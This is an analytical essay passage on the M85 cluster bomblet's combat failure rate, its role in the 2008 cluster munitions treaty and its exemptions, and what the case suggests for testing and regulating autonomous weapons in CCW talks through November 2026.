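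Several important changes came before the study. Norway had stopped using failure rates to judge acceptability by the time of the Oslo conference, and Austria had suspended its M85s before December 2007. At Oslo, ten months before the study, Grethe Østern showed delegates a film of just over three minutes in which the Australian photographer John Rodsted walked through a Lebanese field and counted seven duds in a line. Rodsted concluded that M85s with self-destruct mechanisms "simply do not work". That claim goes too far, since the M85 did better than older types, and a film of duds cannot establish a failure rate. But Borrie describes the film's effect on the room as powerful.

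How negotiators framed the problem also mattered. In the CCW, experts had spent years trying to sort cluster munitions into good and bad types, so anyone who wanted a restriction had to show that a particular type was harmful. Moyes and others in the campaign wanted governments to define the whole class, ban it, and make anyone who wanted an exception argue for it. The draft that went to Dublin in May 2008 followed this approach. It defined cluster munitions broadly, excluded things like smoke and flare dispensers, and left a blank item for any further exclusions.

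This shift in the burden of proof made the study more important. The researchers could not give an average failure rate for the whole of Lebanon, and that uncertainty would have helped the weapon's owners if the researchers had needed to prove it unacceptable. But the burden was now on the owners, who had no evidence of a low failure rate in combat.

Britain went to Dublin still hoping to keep its M85 shells and a helicopter-fired rocket, although the study had been public for more than five months. On 28 May 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, and two days later 107 countries adopted the treaty. The timing suggests that the evidence alone had not persuaded the British government. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, finds that agreement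 on what counted as unacceptable harm came late, after officials had changed their minds, sometimes repeatedly. Changed views of reliability were central to this, but the negotiations also showed the limits of campaigners' influence.

The study probably did more than anything else to defeat the exemption for self-destruct bomblets. The damage in Lebanon had already created demand for a treaty, but that treaty might have banned only the older types. The M85 was the best available argument for such a limited ban, and after the study its defenders had to explain why its failure rate was ten times higher in combat than in tests. France gave up its own self-destruct bomblet, the Ogre, in connection with signing the treaty.

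### What Article 2(2)(c) leaves outside the ban

The negotiators filled the blank item with a different technical exception. The convention defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then takes certain weapons out of that definition, but only if they meet five conditions at once. The M85 meets none of them:

| Condition | M85 in a 155 mm shell |
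|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 or 63 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 0.292 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Burning delay |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

A self-deactivating feature makes a dud unable to fire once an essential part, usually a battery, runs out. Shells that meet all five conditions typically carry two large submunitions that each scan the ground for a vehicle while falling. Germany and Australia wanted such weapons.

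None of the conditions includes a failure rate. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh one and examine its electronics without firing anything, which avoids most of the problems with checking a 1% limit. The conditions also limit the harm if the submunitions fail more often than expected. If every submunition failed, an exempt shell would leave at most nine duds, each too heavy for a small child to carry off easily, while an M85 shell would leave 49 or 63.

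But the treaty requires only that the electronic safeguards be fitted, and sets no standard for how well they must work. King and colleagues point out that firing enough of these expensive weapons to measure a low failure rate would cost far too much. So the negotiators accepted some of the engineering in these weapons on trust, which they had refused to do for the M85. This difference in treatment is easier to defend by the number of submunitions than by their reliability, since a shell that carries two can leave at most two duds.

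### Failure-rate limits after Dublin

The United States adopted a failure-rate limit just as the Oslo states rejected one. In a June 2008 memorandum, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces should use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "after arming". Like Germany's wording, this leaves out bomblets that never arm. But the policy was stricter than the usual tests in requiring the weapons to meet the limit in all the environments where the military meant to use them.

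The limit never took effect. In November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, allowed commanders to keep using the old stocks until better weapons replaced them, and set no new deadline. New purchases still had to meet the 1% limit or have advanced safety features. The reversal is evidence that a government may abandon a limit it set for itself when meeting it would mean giving up weapons it wants. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

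CCW members also kept trying to negotiate a weaker agreement, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The talks collapsed in late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, refused to support the agreement. Borrie records that they thought it would undermine the standard set in Dublin.

Lithuania revived the idea of a technical fix in September 2024, when it gave notice that it would leave the convention. It cited "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct mechanisms" that would "minimize humanitarian concerns". The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first by any state, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025).

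Norwegian People's Aid re-released the M85 study that September in response. In its notice, the organization acknowledges that manufacturers, notably in Russia, have developed new kinds of self-destruct mechanism since 2008, but maintains that no weapon on the market or in development "meaningfully alters" the study's main conclusions. It also argues that small size forces designers to trade reliability against effect, and that guided shells and ordinary high explosive can now do the same job. The notice contains no new field measurements. Its claim about newer weapons is stronger as a challenge to manufacturers to produce combat data than as a prediction that no future bomblet could do better.

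### The newer Israeli submunitions

The most relevant new weapon is the M999, an Israeli 155 mm shell whose makers advertise a very low dud rate. It reportedly carries nine submunitions, just under the treaty's limit of ten, but it is unlikely to meet two other conditions for the exception. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, and a 155 mm shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so nine would leave little weight for the casing and other parts. Each submunition must also seek out a single target, but the M999's are designed to spread fragments against people.

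In November 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel had used cluster munitions, including the M999, in its latest war in Lebanon. Naharnet's *Israel used widely banned cluster munitions in Lebanon, report says* says the finding was based on photographs examined by arms experts. The 2026 survey summarised by Handicap International lists Israeli use in Lebanon among the reports its researchers could not verify. Photographs of remnants can identify a weapon, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number fired, so the advertised rate still cannot be checked against combat results.

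Israel is making cluster munitions again, despite an announcement in 2020 that production had ended, according to Carey (2026) in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States.

By September 2026 no other state had followed Lithuania out of the convention, and Vanuatu had joined, bringing the membership to 112. Members had destroyed 179 million submunitions, and there had been no reports of a member using cluster munitions since the treaty's adoption. Outside the convention, Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar continued to use them in 2025 and 2026, Thailand used them in Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them repeatedly into Israel in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Hezbollah fired them into a town in northern Israel twice in March 2026. In December 2025 the United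 States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other country to vote against it that year.

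## Does the M85 case apply to autonomous weapons?

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since late 2013, and several people who had campaigned against cluster munitions joined those talks. They often cite the 2008 treaty but draw different lessons from it.

### Who draws the comparison

Some governments argue that autonomous weapons need no new treaty because states already review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada replied at a Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meeting in March 2019 that many owners of cluster munitions had presumably carried out such reviews, acquired the weapons anyway, and later joined a treaty banning them (Hannon, 2019). He found it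 hard to see why existing law should be enough for autonomous weapons when it had not been enough for cluster munitions, which are much simpler.

Hannon said "presumably" because states do not publish their reviews. Nobody outside those governments knows whether the M85's reviewers saw a failure rate of 0.74% or 2%, or whether they considered duds at all. The reviews may have been correct, because a reviewer asks whether existing law forbids a weapon, and before 2008 no treaty specifically banned cluster munitions. The history shows that a weapon can pass a review and still turn out to be unacceptable, but not that the reviewers made mistakes.

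The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, made a more detailed case in April 2016. It knew of fewer than thirty states with a review process. No international body oversees these reviews, and a state that rejects a weapon has no duty to tell anyone. The group suggested borrowing from the regulation of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power, for example by requiring a new review when new evidence of harm emerges. Such a rule could have mattered for the M85, because the evidence against the weapon came from the field, years after armies had bought it.

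Richard Moyes, who edited the M85 study and later coordinated the campaign Stop Killer Robots, predicts in Article 36's *Autonomous weapons* that armies will defend these weapons by confining them to a "partition", a limited area and period within which a commander judges that attacks will be lawful. He concedes that this can sound reasonable. If everyone in a building is an enemy fighter, it is hard to call it illegal to send in a machine that attacks only inside the building and then stops. But he sees no clear limit on how far the partition could grow. Armies would say they were weighing the risks "case by case", as they did for years with cluster munitions while they "did nothing to investigate and assess" the harm to civilians.

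Britain's use of the M85 in Iraq supports the complaint about missing investigations, but it is no guide to whether partitions would grow.

Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch treats the 2008 treaty as a model for how to negotiate. In Just Security (2023), she lists four advantages of the Oslo Process over the CCW: a goal that all participants accepted at the start, a short deadline, rules that allowed a vote, and the inclusion of survivors and campaigners. In May 2023 she also cited NATO states' refusal to send Ukraine cluster munitions as a sign of the treaty's success, but the United States began sending them that July.

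All three writers refer to cluster munitions in general, and none names the M85. Docherty's argument, and most of Hannon's, would hold even if the M85 had worked as promised. The M85 is evidence on the narrower question of whether a safeguard that passes its tests will also protect civilians in war.

### The case for built-in safeguards

Some governments say that autonomy can help protect civilians. A 2018 working paper that the United States submitted to the CCW reportedly lists self-destruct mechanisms among the benefits of autonomous functions. In September 2026 a Russian delegate said that autonomous weapons had big advantages for limiting harm and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

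Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, because they are frightened, tired or badly informed. An autonomous weapon has no life to protect, so it does not need to shoot first. It could wait for a clearer view or call off an attack if a bus drove up, which the M85 could not do. Engineers can also test its software in millions of simulated attacks, log every real one and correct the errors they find.

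Experience with other dangerous technologies gives this view some support. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes "high reliability theory", which holds that well-run organisations can operate very hazardous systems safely. Air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, for example, have fewer accidents than one would expect. The theory's supporters think backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts.

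Defenders of autonomous weapons can also draw an argument from the cluster munitions treaty. The vehicle-seeking shells that Article 2(2)(c) exempts are autonomous weapons by the usual definition. The governments that rejected the M85 were therefore willing to trust target-seeking electronics, at least in small numbers. Moyes accepts that these shells are a precedent and finds it worrying.

### Would the tests mislead again?

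The gap between tests and war could easily be wider for autonomous weapons than it was for the M85. The ground and the firing conditions in Lebanon differed from those at Hjerkinn, but nobody in either place was trying to make the bomblets fail. An enemy of an autonomous weapon will jam its radio link, feed its sensors false signals and set out decoys, and will learn from each attack. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which UNIDIR quotes, defined failure to include human error, enemy countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". That is a much more realistic measure than the M85's hazardous dud rate, but testers can only count failures in situations they have thought to create.

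Simulation makes it easy to test large samples, but the results apply only to the simulator. Under the formula used for the M85, a tester needs 2,995 attacks without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 hits the wrong target. That is a lot of live firings but very few computer runs. However, a tester could not learn from even a million perfect runs how the weapon will treat a type of civilian vehicle that nobody put into the simulation. At a CCW session recorded in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

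Backups could also fail in the way the M85's did. Its two fuzes shared a detonator, and in an autonomous weapon the shared part might be a camera or a set of training images. Suppose the targeting software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 case out of 100, and a second program misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. If the two programs fail independently, 1 mistake in 10,000 gets through. Now suppose that a tenth of the first program's mistakes have a cause, such as fog in front of the shared camera, that always defeats the second one too:

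0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 900, or eleven times worse. More than 90% of the remaining mistakes come from the shared cause, so a third program using the same camera would hardly help.

A human supervisor seems a more independent backup, but UNIDIR warns that people often over-rely on automated systems and often do not know what the machine is doing. A commander might also give up supervision to keep radio silence and surprise the enemy. Safety features can also encourage risk-taking, as Human Rights Watch suspected when it wrote that the M85 had "lulled" the British. UNIDIR even calls redundancy "a cause of accidents", because extra parts can interact in ways nobody foresees. The M85 does not support so strong a claim, because its backup probably prevented a good share of the duds, although it made clearance harder.

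### Which figure, and who holds the data?

A manufacturer could again choose a flattering measure. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 1% of the vehicles it selects for attack would be civilian. But in a district with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would select about 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so half its targets would be civilian. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy in both places. A buyer would need to know the share of attacks that hit civilians, which depends on where the army uses the weapon.

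Software can record what a weapon detected and why it fired, which is far better evidence than anyone had about the M85. But the army would own those records and might not share them. King and colleagues could study the M85 without Israel's firing data because the duds and shell parts were still in the fields, whereas researchers can't tell from a burnt-out car whether a person or a program selected it as a target. An autonomous weapon's error rate could therefore be even harder for outside researchers to measure than the M85's dud rate.

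### Where the comparison is weak

A wrong attack does its harm immediately, rather than years later as a dud may. Armies also have more reason to notice wrong attacks, which waste ammunition and may hit their own troops. The two problems need different remedies. A self-destruct mechanism can stop a crashed drone from becoming a dud, and the M85's record is directly relevant to that mechanism, but it is much weaker evidence about software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

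Software also fails in a different pattern, because every copy can share the same fault. If 1,000 weapons each have an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail. If there is instead a 1% chance that all 1,000 share a serious fault, the expected number of failures is still ten, but either none or all of them will fail. An average failure rate does not distinguish between these cases. However, engineers who find a software fault can send a correction to every copy, which was not possible for M85s in a depot.

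The M85 was more reliable than the bomblets it replaced, but governments banned it anyway because they could choose to have no cluster munitions at all. It is fairer to compare autonomous weapons with whatever the army would otherwise use, which might be the same drone with a person approving each attack. Their defenders usually compare them with human soldiers instead. The number of attacks also matters. If the machine makes half as many mistakes per attack but the army attacks three times as often, total mistakes rise by 50%.

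The M85 is also only one weapon, and campaigners remember it because it disappointed. They have little reason to cite safety devices that worked, so its failure is not evidence of how often such devices fail in general. It does show that a well-made product can perform far worse in war than in a large trial. That is a good reason to ask for combat data before accepting a promised safeguard, although governments would still have to decide what to permit in the meantime.

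Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on error rates. In an earlier statement to the CCW, Mines Action Canada argued that no weapons review can settle whether an algorithm should be allowed to kill without meaningful human control.

### What the proposed rules rely on

A CCW group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, combined several kinds of rule:

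| Kind of rule | Example from the draft | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No use if the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited | "prohibited" |
| Limit on use | Restrictions on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | "should" |
| Technical safeguard | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | "should" |
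| Procedure | Legal reviews, realistic simulations, training | "should" |

The draft's prohibitions largely repeat existing law. Its technical safeguard has the same weakness as Britain's proposal to exempt any bomblet with a "fail-safe mechanism". Because of the words "and/or", a state could comply by fitting only a self-destruct device, and the draft sets no standard for how well the device must work.

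The limits on use are more promising because they cap the harm when the technology fails. For example, limiting a weapon to one attack means it can make at most one wrong attack. Article 2(2)(c) similarly limits the number of submunitions, but that number doesn't change after a shell is built, whereas an operator could change a software limit right after an inspection.

By August 2026 the draft had lost one of these limits. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), earlier versions allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this limit restored because a bus that carries soldiers one day may carry civilians the next. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It urged states to keep the requirement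 to test in "realistic and variable operational environments", the provision closest to the lesson of the M85 trials.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human control create no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript. Even so, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

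### The outcome in November 2026

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Political support for new rules looked broad. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October, and that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by that date, but the CCW requires more than a majority to act.

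The wording grew weaker over the last night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the pro-treaty group Lex International. At about two in the morning on 21 November, under the proposed text, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

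ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it also fell short. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The new mandate leaves open whether an eventual agreement would rest on technical safeguards, limits on use or prohibitions.

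Supporters of a treaty could now take the subject outside the CCW, as Norway did with cluster munitions. Hannon, commenting on Løvold's report, wrote that there were still pathways to a treaty but that "they do not lead through the CCW". Russia and the United States would probably stay out of such a treaty, as they did in 2008.
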